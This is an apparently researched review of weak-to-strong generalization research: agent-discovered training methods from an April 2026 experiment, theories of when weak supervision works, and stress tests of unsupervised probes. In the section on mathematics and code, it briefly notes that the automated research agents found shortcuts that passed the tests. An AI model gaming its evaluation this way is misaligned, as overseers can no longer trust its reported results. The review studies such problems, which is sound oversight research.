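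The first two signals make sense if the supervisor's errors are scattered, because a wrong label surrounded by right ones stands out and the method drops it. But if the supervisor gets a whole cluster wrong, each wrong label matches its neighbours and the method keeps the cluster. The basic control would be training on a random half with the same class balance, followed by runs that leave out one signal at a time. The name "overlap density" comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), where it concerns examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The agents' four signals do not measure this directly.

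Earlier results give some reason for caution about this method in particular. The research group EleutherAI had tested a range of changes to weak-to-strong training, including filters that used nearest neighbours and simple classifiers. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. The agents may have found a combination that works where single filters did not, or one that suits only this dataset.

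MDL Curriculum (0.68) is named after minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that compresses it most. In practice it is a simple training schedule. The student trains for two passes on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. This relies on the supervisor's confidence tracking its accuracy, and on the student keeping what it learned from the cleaner half once it trains on the noisier labels. The worst case would be wrong labels that the supervisor was confident in, since the student would learn them first.

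The score is surprisingly high for such a small change. One of the human-tuned baselines also trained the student on confident weak labels and scored at most 0.23. So either the second phase adds at least 0.45 PGR, or much of the gain comes from the details of the schedule. Running the first phase alone with the agents' settings would distinguish these explanations, as would keeping the schedule but picking the first half at random.

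Epiplexity (0.62), the lowest-scoring of the five, replaces the weak labels and then reduces the confidence of some of the new ones. It splits the training data in two, trains the strong model on each half's weak labels, and uses each resulting model to label the other half. It then trains a trial model on the new labels and records how much the loss on each example falls between the first encounter and the last. The 60% of examples with the largest falls keep their new labels. The method moves the other labels towards 0.5, and moves them further when the fall is smaller. For an example ranked halfway down the remaining 40%, the label moves a quarter of the way to 0.5, so 0.9 becomes 0.8.

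*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the original quantity as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and warns that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. The agents' fall in loss is a crude substitute. If the model gets an example right from the start, its loss can't fall much, so the method treats it as noise, whereas a wrong label that the model memorizes shows a large fall. Replacing the fall in loss with a random ranking would show whether the measure contributes anything beyond the fresh labels.

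### Random labels as a test of the weak supervisor's part

The 0.93 method's PGR is near 1, but this does not show that the strong student learned a great deal from weak supervision. The method uses weak labels to fix the probe's sign, to help weight the examples, and as targets in the warm-up. But it mostly samples examples where the weak label matches the probe's answer, and on those examples the label adds no new answer.

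Suppose, for example, that the probe is right on 80% of the training examples and the supervisor on 60%, and that their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer in 48% of cases (0.8 × 0.6) and on the wrong one in 8% (0.2 × 0.4). Keeping only the labels on which they agree therefore raises label accuracy from 60% to 86% (48 out of 56). If coin flips replaced the supervisor's labels, they would match the probe half the time, and the same selection would raise their accuracy from 50% to 80%.

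The coin would choose the wrong sign half the time, and 80% of the selected labels would then be wrong. With 1,000 examples and the figures above, a real supervisor at 60% accuracy would choose the wrong sign less than once in ten thousand times. Under these assumptions, the weak supervisor's most important contribution is choosing between the two signs.

Replacing the weak labels with random ones, and running each method otherwise unchanged, would measure the real dependence. For the 0.93 method, researchers would also need to report accuracy with the sign corrected, since otherwise a few runs with the wrong sign would look like a complete failure. The methods' steps imply rather different results:

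| Method | What the weak labels do | Expected result with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and evolution strategy | Fix the sign, weight examples, serve as warm-up targets | High accuracy in runs that happen to get the right sign, very low in the others |
| EM Posterior | Combine with the strong model's prior | Close to training on the prior alone |
| Overlap Density | Serve as targets and decide which examples to keep | Near chance |
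| MDL Curriculum | Serve as targets and set the order of training | Near chance |
| Epiplexity | Train the models that produce the new labels | Near chance |

Accuracy near chance would mean a negative PGR, because the weak supervisor is more accurate than that. A less drastic version of the test would use several supervisors of different accuracy. A method that mainly draws on the strong model should be about equally accurate with all of them, while one that learns from the supervisor should become less accurate as the labels get worse.

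Wen and colleagues do not report such a test for any method. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of their public code repository, lists five baseline procedures and mentions neither a random-label control nor the discovered methods. The summary may leave things out, so this is weak evidence about the code.

If the 0.93 method turned out to need almost nothing from the supervisor, it would still be within the experiment's rules. Wen and colleagues explicitly allowed methods that draw out the strong model's abilities without relying on generalization from weak labels, and unsupervised elicitation was one of their human-tuned baselines. Such a method would even have an advantage, because human supervisors could contribute very little and still get good results. But its score would be evidence of how well the strong model represents people's preferences, and much weaker evidence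 about when weak supervision works. Improving the human labels would also hardly make the method safer.

### The method behind 0.97

None of the five published methods reached the headline PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues refer to the top-scoring method only as their best idea, and neither their write-up nor Anthropic's summary names it or gives its steps. It may be a later version of the published method that scored 0.93, or a different method.

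This has caused some confusion about a later trial on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In its summary, Anthropic says it tried the agents' "most effective method" there, so The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the winning method had failed in production. The technical write-up identifies the method as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, and calls it only one of the top-performing ideas. The write-up is the better source because it is more specific and closer to the experiment. By its account, the one method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 was not the winner.

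### Mathematics and code

The researchers tested the 0.97 method and a second discovered method on other data, from the mathematics and coding tasks, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. The 0.97 method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned baseline on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

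The evidence is limited to two methods, two new tasks and one pair of Qwen models. The researchers kept each method's components fixed but allowed retuning of its settings for the new data. They do not say how they chose those settings. If they chose them by PGR, they used correct labels from the new task, which a supervisor in the real case would not have.

Good scores on these two tasks also don't rule out a shortcut, since the shortcuts that agents found there passed tests on unfamiliar questions too. Nobody has suggested that the 0.97 method deliberately uses one, but a method that looks for whatever the strong model represents most prominently could pick one up by accident. In mathematics, for instance, a student might learn to recognize the most common answer to a problem, which is usually right. Scoring the student separately on problems where the most common answer is wrong would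 show whether it did. If the 0.94 score held on those problems, it would be much stronger evidence against a shortcut.

Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions (the answers it gives before any training on the task), which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. This explanation is plausible, and it is the right kind of mechanistic hypothesis because it specifies a signal and when that signal should be missing. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and other differences between code and mathematics could explain the failure equally well. For instance, the weak supervisor may have been worse on code, or its errors may have been more like the student's.

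The researchers could have predicted before the transfer test that this method would do well on mathematics and fail on code, because they had already measured zero-shot performance on all three tasks as one of their baselines. They do not report doing so. Researchers could still run this test on new tasks by measuring zero-shot accuracy, predicting the order of the PGRs, and then training. The test should include the 0.97 method, whose score fell by half between mathematics and code, a drop the write-up does not explain.

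### A production model

In the Sonnet 4 trial, Wen and colleagues ran EM Posterior on a dataset of helpfulness preferences, using Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the trial alone cannot show which change mattered.

The researchers blame the prior, because the strong model's margins between replies A and B were too small to correct many labels. This explanation is better supported than the one for code, because the method's own arithmetic also supports it. If the strong model gives A a probability of 47.5% and a supervisor with 60% accuracy picks A, Bayes' rule puts A at about 58%, so the weak label stands with almost the same confidence as before. When most examples look like this, EM Posterior is nearly the same as ordinary training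 on weak labels, and we should expect a gain close to zero.

They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's preferences properly, since they tried only a forced choice with a single-letter answer. Letting the model reason before it chooses, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to each reply as a continuation, might give larger margins, but nobody has reported testing this. A model can also be confident and wrong, so for the explanation to hold, the new margins would have to be more accurate as well as larger, and the gain from EM Posterior would have to rise with them.

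## What theory says about when weak supervision works

Wen and colleagues explained the failures on code and on Sonnet 4 only after seeing them. A mathematical theory could improve on this by specifying in advance when a student must beat its supervisor. Researchers have published several such theories since 2024. They attribute the student's advantage to quite different sources, and their proofs cover models far simpler than a language model.

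### When disagreement measures the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks with numerical answers. They measure how far apart two predictors are by the average squared difference between their outputs. The distance between the trained student and the weak labels is the misfit, and their theorem is

student error ≤ weak error − misfit

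If the weak supervisor's error is 0.30 and the trained student differs from the weak labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The theorem assumes the strong model can represent the truth, so a ceiling student would have no error. The PGR, calculated from errors instead of accuracies, is then at least 0.10 / 0.30, or one third.

A researcher can calculate this guaranteed gain without hidden labels, because the misfit depends only on the student's outputs and the weak labels.

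The proof is geometric. Each predictor is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their outputs. The weak supervisor is W, the truth is T and the trained student is S. The theorem assumes that the set of points fine-tuning can reach contains T and is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Training picks S, the point in the set nearest to W.

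1. A small step from S towards T stays inside the set, because the set is convex.
2. That step cannot lead closer to W, because S is already the nearest point. The angle at S between the directions to T and to W is therefore at least 90 degrees.
3. In a triangle with such an angle at S, the squared length of WT is at least the sum of the squared lengths of WS and ST. In the example, 0.30 ≥ 0.10 + ST², so ST² is at most 0.20.

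When training adjusts only a model's last linear layer, the reachable set is flat, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit. The student then improves because it cannot represent, and so cannot copy, part of the supervisor's error.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth matters a lot. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the best reachable point misses the truth by a small error ε. This adds a term of order √ε to the bound, along with further terms for limited data. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is as large as the gain in the example.

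*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small example in which the misfit is misleading. Each input carries three independent signals, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student cannot detect v, so it learns 2u + z, and the misfit is v² = 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. With the same misfit, the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. The inputs, the weak labels and the student are the same in both cases, so even unlimited unlabelled data would not show which case a researcher is in.

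### From squared error to classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes the one behind cross-entropy. Each comes from a bowl-shaped function φ:

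D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y) × (x − y)

This is the height of the curve at x above the tangent line drawn at y. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives back the squared difference. The reachable set must still be convex, though for mixtures of k strong models they prove a version with an error term that goes to zero as k grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both assumptions, convexity and a student that can represent the truth. They average over the randomness of training as well as over the data, and the inequality then holds with one extra term on the right. For squared error the term is

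2 × √(student error) × √(gap to the average teacher)

The average teacher is a hypothetical predictor that averages the predictions of the many weak supervisors, trained on other samples or with other seeds, that could have led to the same student. If the student matches the average teacher, the extra term is zero and the original inequality holds.

With a weak error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10, the inequality guarantees an improvement only if the gap is below about 0.008. The misfit is the sum of this gap and the variation of individual supervisors around their average, so the guarantee requires more than nine-tenths of the misfit to come from quirks of the particular supervisor that another training run would not repeat. If every such supervisor makes the same error, the average teacher makes it too, and so does a student that matches the average teacher. This is discouraging for human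 supervision, because people often share biases.

Xu and colleagues also give a linear regression example in which a large enough student approaches its average teacher, which is one reason bigger students should gain more. For cross-entropy, their analysis favours students that make confident predictions, which fits the earlier success of the auxiliary confidence loss.

None of these inequalities applies directly to the PGR in the April 2026 experiment, because that PGR is calculated from accuracy. When a question has two possible answers, the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is the share of questions on which it corrects a wrong weak label minus the share on which it overturns a right one. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and its student on 79.4%, and they disagree on 30%. The student must have corrected the supervisor on 24.7% of questions and overturned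 a right answer on 5.3%. Its gain of 19.4 points is smaller than the disagreement of 30. The misfit inequality would require the gain to be at least as large as the disagreement, but a gain in accuracy can never be larger, so the inequality could hold for accuracy only if the student never overturned a correct label.

### Errors that have correctly labelled neighbours

Misfit measures a gain, while *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from the data that produce it. In the paper's running example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. A student that works from sentence embeddings has trouble copying it, because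 two reviews that say the same thing, one with "incredible" and one without, have nearly the same embedding.

Such similar examples are called neighbours, and the theory concerns how the wrong weak labels are distributed among them. Expansion with constant c means, roughly, that any large enough set of correctly labelled examples has a proportionate number of neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If c is 0.8, for instance, a set with half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The student must also be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbours the same answer. If it learns the correct labels, it will then carry them over to the mislabelled neighbours.

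For a student that is robust everywhere, the resulting bound within one class is

student error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. With α = 0.20, c = 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, close to half the supervisor's. Disagreement raises this bound, whereas it lowers the misfit bound. The two are compatible because expansion limits how small the disagreement can get. A disagreement of zero would make the bound negative, which is impossible, so under these conditions no fully robust student can copy the weak labels perfectly.

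Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using a paraphrasing model to generate neighbours. The errors below are the worst of five training runs, measured on reviews that the rule had labelled.

| True sentiment | Measured expansion | Weak error | Upper limit from theory | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

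The theory guaranteed an improvement for negative reviews but not for positive ones, and the student improved only on the negative ones. It also did much better than chance on reviews without a weak label, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

The test is small, with one dataset and a linear student, but unlike the explanations in the April experiment, it includes a measured condition that separates success from failure. However, measuring that condition required the correct labels, because the researchers had to know which weak labels were wrong. They also searched for the worst-expanding set by trial and error, because finding it exactly is computationally intractable, so the true constant may be lower than the measured one.

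### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

Shin and colleagues build on expansion to explain how a student can learn something its supervisor cannot detect. In their model of the data, an example may contain an easy pattern, which both the weak supervisor and the strong student can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. The supervisor labels examples with the easy pattern reliably and does badly on the rest. Its labels are therefore reliable on examples with both patterns, called overlaps. The student can learn the hard pattern from these overlaps and use it on examples where the easy one is missing.

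Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, 600 have only the easy pattern, 150 have both and 250 have only the hard one. If the supervisor is right on 95% of examples with the easy pattern and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is about 84%. A student that learns to use the hard pattern equally well reaches 95%. It learns the hard pattern only from the 150 examples that have both, so adding thousands of easy-only examples would not help. When very few examples have both patterns, the student may even get worse on the easy examples.

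Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, reach a similar conclusion by analyzing training with gradient descent. Their supervisor is a linear network that can only guess on examples without the easy signal, and their student is a two-layer network that could in principle classify every example correctly. The student needs enough examples with both the easy and the hard signal. With plenty of data, it corrects the weak labels early in training, but in experiments it lost nearly all of this gain when training continued until it fitted the weak labels perfectly.

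Overlaps aren't marked in a dataset, so Shin and colleagues propose a way to find them without correct labels. Their algorithm treats the examples on which the supervisor is least confident as hard-only. Among the rest, it treats those most similar to some hard-only example as overlaps, since overlaps share the hard pattern with hard-only examples. Overlap density is the proportion of overlaps in a dataset, and Shin and colleagues mainly suggest using it to decide which source to collect more data from.

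The agents' Overlap Density shares its name and some features with the algorithm published by Shin and colleagues. It selects examples by the supervisor's confidence and by similarity, needs no correct labels, and tends to avoid the examples on which the supervisor is least sure. But it leaves out the comparison with hard-only examples, which the published algorithm uses to separate overlaps from easy examples. Instead, it favours examples in crowded regions whose weak labels match those of their neighbours. Plain easy examples fit that description well, so the agents' method could be keeping examples that the published algorithm would discard. Its preference for a confidence of around 89% makes this less likely, because it passes over the examples that the supervisor finds easiest.

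The two methods also differ in that Shin and colleagues look for more data with many overlaps, whereas the agents' method discards half of a fixed dataset. According to the published theory, this does not hurt the student on the hard pattern as long as the discarded half contains no overlaps. To check whether the method's name is accurate, one could run the published detector on the examples it keeps and on a random half with the same class balance. If the share of overlaps is about the same in both, the published theory does not explain the method's score.

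### What pre-training contributes

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels would draw out knowledge the strong model already had. Most theories so far assume that the strong model can already represent the truth or use the hard pattern. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens when the strong model starts without this advantage.

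In the theoretical model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional space, and learning the task means finding that direction. A randomly initialized student starts almost perpendicular to it. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical correlation is about 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees. For hard targets, a student that starts there makes essentially no progress when the number of examples is proportional to d, even if every label is correct. The ceiling student then does worse than the weak supervisor, so there is no gap to recover.

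Pre-training helps by starting the student close to the right direction. Let r be the student's distance from it. Within a certain region around the right direction, the pull of training towards the truth is at least

μr² − φr

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in and φ limits how far the weak supervisor's bias can push it off course. This is positive while r is larger than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the guaranteed improvement stops at a distance of 0.2, and only a less biased supervisor would extend it. The proven region is tiny, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the functions Yao and colleagues worked out, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

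They also tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pre-training failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later. It rose with the degree to which the models represented concepts as linear directions in their hidden states. This is only a correlation, and both could follow from more pre-training, but it is some of the most direct evidence from language models on any of these theories.

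*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) describes how weak supervision draws out what a strong model has already learned. In the paper's two-layer network, pre-training has confined each task to a small subspace of dimension s but has not identified which direction within it matters. The weak model has learned that direction approximately, for one task. The strong model generates inputs concentrated in the subspace and trains on the weak model's outputs. It finds the direction in about s^1.5 steps, regardless of the full space's dimension. With s = 100, that is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Training the weak model in a 10,000-dimensional space would take on the order of 10 billion examples for a target of the fourth degree.

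This supports the idea that eliciting an ability needs much less supervision than teaching it. It does not explain why a strong model would become more accurate than its weak supervisor on the supervisor's own task, because the guaranteed bound on the strong model's error in the learned direction is never lower than the weak model's error. The strong model's advantage is that it keeps its other abilities, provided it uses enough neurons for them.

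### Gains without a stronger student

A student can also outperform its teacher even if it starts with no advantage and has no extra capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for linear regression where teacher and student are the same kind of model and both train to completion. The teacher learns from correct labels with added noise, and the student then learns from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

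A student model with p coefficients, trained on m labels from a teacher, recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly, mistakes included, if m is at least p. If m is smaller, many settings of the coefficients fit the labels, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest coefficients. That setting can't contain everything the teacher learned. The student is better than its teacher if the missing part is mostly noise, and worse if it is mostly signal. Which values of m help depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary. They can be all values below p, a single range, or two separate ranges.

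Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's gain. The same effect could explain part of the agents' results, because Overlap Density trains on half of the weak labels and a random half might already do better than the full set. The control with a random half would then measure the effect of using fewer labels as well as the quality of the selection.

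Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse very wide students in which only the last layer learns. If error is scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, the student's error can never fall below the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.30 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.09. For simple targets, a well-chosen stopping time achieves an improvement of this order. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with the teacher's error. These results rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked in simulations but did not prove for the network itself.

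The best stopping time in the formula depends on the complexity of the target and on the teacher's error, and a researcher without correct labels doesn't know either of these. This supports Hase's objection to early stopping.

### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Li and Cai show that the most accurate of several supervisors is not always the best teacher, because a less accurate one may make errors of a kind the student ignores. For a student that trains only a linear layer, each supervisor's error has a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out. The student's performance depends only on the sum of the inherited part and the error it would have with correct labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

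A modest number of correct labels is enough to choose between the supervisors, though unlabelled data alone is not, because with m supervisors at most m − 1 unknown directions affect the choice, however large the student is. The theorem requires these labels to come from the task itself, so correct answers to easier questions would not satisfy it.

EM Posterior estimates how often the supervisor is right on different kinds of examples. Li and Cai's argument implies that this is not quite the right quantity to estimate, because it doesn't distinguish errors the student would copy from those it wouldn't.

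### How well the theories fit the discovered methods

Most of these theorems concern a student that trains on the labels as given, which is close to what the human-tuned baselines do in the April experiment. The discovered methods first change the labels, select among them, or add a signal that does not come from the supervisor. A misfit theorem could still apply after EM Posterior has corrected the labels, but it would only compare the student with the corrected labels and could not show whether the correction improved them.

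The theories predict some of the pattern. If weak labels mainly draw out what the strong model learned in pre-training, then a method that relies on that model's own answers should do worse where those answers are poor, as the second method did on code. This predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size, because Yao and colleagues' theorem has no term for a model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Expansion is low where errors cluster, and Overlap Density should fail there too.

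Expansion also suggests that the evolution strategy in the 0.93 method, which rewards a student for giving the same verdict when two replies swap places, should raise accuracy mostly on pairs where the supervisor's verdict changes with the order. The swapped pair can count as a neighbour of the original. If the supervisor mislabels a pair only because of the order, it labels the swapped version correctly, and consistency helps the student fix the mistake. But a supervisor that mislabels a pair because it prefers longer replies will mislabel both versions, so consistency doesn't help. Researchers could check this with the hidden labels they already have.

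These theories do not cover the probe that supplies most of the information in the 0.93 method, and none of them would have predicted a PGR near 0.97.

There is still a reasonable case for studying linear models. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues find that a linear student can filter out noise from its teacher's training. They note that very wide networks behave like linear models over fixed features, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning language models approximately follows the same mathematics. But Burns and colleagues got better results from full fine-tuning than from training a linear layer on fixed features, so what the approximation leaves out matters for weak supervision. Li and Cai explicitly exclude nonlinear fine-tuning and retuning settings for different labels, both of which the April agents were free to do.

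The larger difficulty is that every account works in its own model, so the proofs alone cannot show which mechanism operates in a Qwen student. Experiments could, because the accounts predict different effects when one thing changes in plain weak-to-strong training:

| Account | What to change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average teacher (Xu and colleagues) | Retrain the supervisor on other samples | The student fixes errors that vary between supervisors and keeps those they share |
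| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | Remove correctly labelled neighbours of weak errors | Those errors survive in the student |
| Overlap (Shin and colleagues) | Replace overlaps with easy-only examples | Accuracy falls on hard-only examples |
| Pre-training (Yao and colleagues) | Start from earlier checkpoints | The gain is absent at first, then appears quickly |
| Sample bottleneck (Zeinalpour and Najafi) | Add more weak labels | The gain eventually shrinks |
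| Early stopping (Oliveira and Paquette) | Train for longer | The student approaches its supervisor |

Two of these tests already have partial results from language models. The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints behaved as the pre-training account predicts, and the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw fits the early-stopping account. So more than one mechanism is probably involved, and a search that keeps whatever raises the PGR doesn't have to distinguish them.

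## Stress tests of whether a method follows the truth

Researchers have tested methods by changing one suspected cause of their success or failure and then measuring accuracy again. In most of these experiments, the suspected cause is a salient feature, a property of the data that a model represents strongly whether or not the supervisor wants the model to use it. Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary score whether a method finds the right answer or a salient feature that happens to match it.

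### Equally accurate labels with different errors

In the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit whatever labels they received.

To test whether ease of copying matters, the team made artificial weak labels. In one version, the supervisor and student were both simple classifiers that answered science questions using a language model's hidden states, but the supervisor had only some of the hidden-state values and the student had all of them. The student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and was hardly more accurate. The team then randomly flipped some correct labels to match the supervisor's accuracy with errors that followed no pattern. The student trained on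 these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

In experiments with fine-tuned language models, the researchers kept the error rate fixed and put the errors on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the examples that were hardest for the ceiling student. PGR differed greatly between these versions, so the kind of error matters as well as the number.

In the most extreme version, every prompt included a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. Plain fine-tuning had an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The misfit account would suggest this result, since a student that can easily represent all of its supervisor's errors tends to learn them. Future models that are very good at predicting people's opinions might be able to represent their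 supervisors' errors this easily without the added sentence.

### Making the right answer more salient

Burns and colleagues also suspected that reward modelling went badly because pretrained models do not represent people's preferences strongly enough. They trained the models further on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings, and PGR rose by roughly 10–20%. The ceiling student had the same extra training, so a higher ceiling does not explain the gain. But the extra text may have taught the models about the task as well as making it more salient.

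A second experiment measured salience more directly. On a group of language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the pretrained model's hidden states reached 72% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 78% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on labels with many errors therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the hidden states, which is good evidence that weak labels can draw out something the model already represents.

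If this is how weak supervision works, pushing a student towards what it already represents might help on most tasks. EleutherAI tried several ways of doing so, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The researchers began with 25 datasets and dropped four on which every model was nearly perfect. Plain weak-to-strong training beat the supervisor on all 21 that remained, but the changes to it mostly failed:

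- **Retraining.** They trained a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, and then did it again. This did not consistently help.
- **Probes.** They trained nearest-neighbour and linear probes on the student's hidden states and used them to predict answers, to replace the weak labels, or to drop the 10% of examples where probe and label disagreed most. The results were poor on many datasets and better than plain training on a few.
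- **Modified losses.** None was convincingly better. A version of the confidence loss won on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It estimates that this model pair is in a size range where the confidence loss also had little effect in OpenAI's experiments, so the results may not extend to larger models. Another possible explanation for the unevenness is that the most salient feature is the right answer on some datasets and something else on others. EleutherAI expects a student repeatedly retrained on its own answers to end up with whatever is most salient to it, whether or not that relates to the task.

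### Probes that find a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues tested this possibility on CCS, the unsupervised probe that the agents' 0.93 method starts with. They proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property can have a loss of zero. Let h be 1 if a question has the property, such as an even number of words, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version of the question and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero as well. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the probe's outputs depend only on h and not on the answer to the question.

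The proof shows only that such probes are possible. A real probe is a simple function of the hidden states, so it might be unable to compute h, or training might never find it. The researchers therefore added distractions to real data to see what the probes learned.

In the first experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla read film reviews, and the probes had to separate positive from negative ones. The researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, sorted the prompts by their last word. CCS did the same in many of its 50 runs, sometimes perfectly.

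Real data rarely contains anything so odd, so the next experiment added an opinion, also chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. The prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the text in question, but it did include examples in which she answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have, though CCS did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so a test without companies would have given little sign that some of them matched Alice's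 answers. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic in this experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency checks will solve the problem. A model that predicts human writing needs to represent what many different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had hoped there would be few enough features that are this consistent to check each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many. Their experiments show that a consistency loss alone is not enough to identify the right one, though they do not settle how many there are.

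### Three challenges for unsupervised methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, moved from artificial distractions to problems they expect in real use. A dataset may have features more salient than the truth. It may contain far more correct examples than incorrect ones, or the reverse. Some of its questions may have no factual answer, or none that the model could know. Standard test data usually has none of these problems, so it may make methods look better than they are.

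They also tested a wider range of methods, each using a pretrained Llama 3.1 model to judge whether a statement was true, without letting the model reason first. Some methods only prompted the model, and one of these, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly gave it its own earlier answers as examples. Others trained probes with CCS or PCA. An easy-to-hard probe learned from correct labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks. The researchers added two methods of their own, one that combined many unsupervised probes into an ensemble and one that combined unsupervised training with easy labels.

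As in the original CCS experiments, the researchers used correct labels to set the sign of the purely unsupervised probes, so a wrong sign cannot explain the failures.

**Salient features.** In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem from GSM8K. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt added that a professor supported one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and within 2 with a change of tense. This comparison suggests that more salient distractions do more damage, which a single failure would not have shown.

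The second test used distractions already in the data rather than added text. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. The prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, but every method except ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The PCA ensembles and every other method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

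**Imbalanced data.** If every claim in the training data is correct, the "true" version in every contrast pair is true. Subtracting the averages, as CCS does before training, should then remove the signal the probe needs. CCS and PCA probes got significantly worse on GSM8K when every training solution was correct. By the same reasoning, they should have got worse when every solution was incorrect, but they did as well as with balanced data, or better. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

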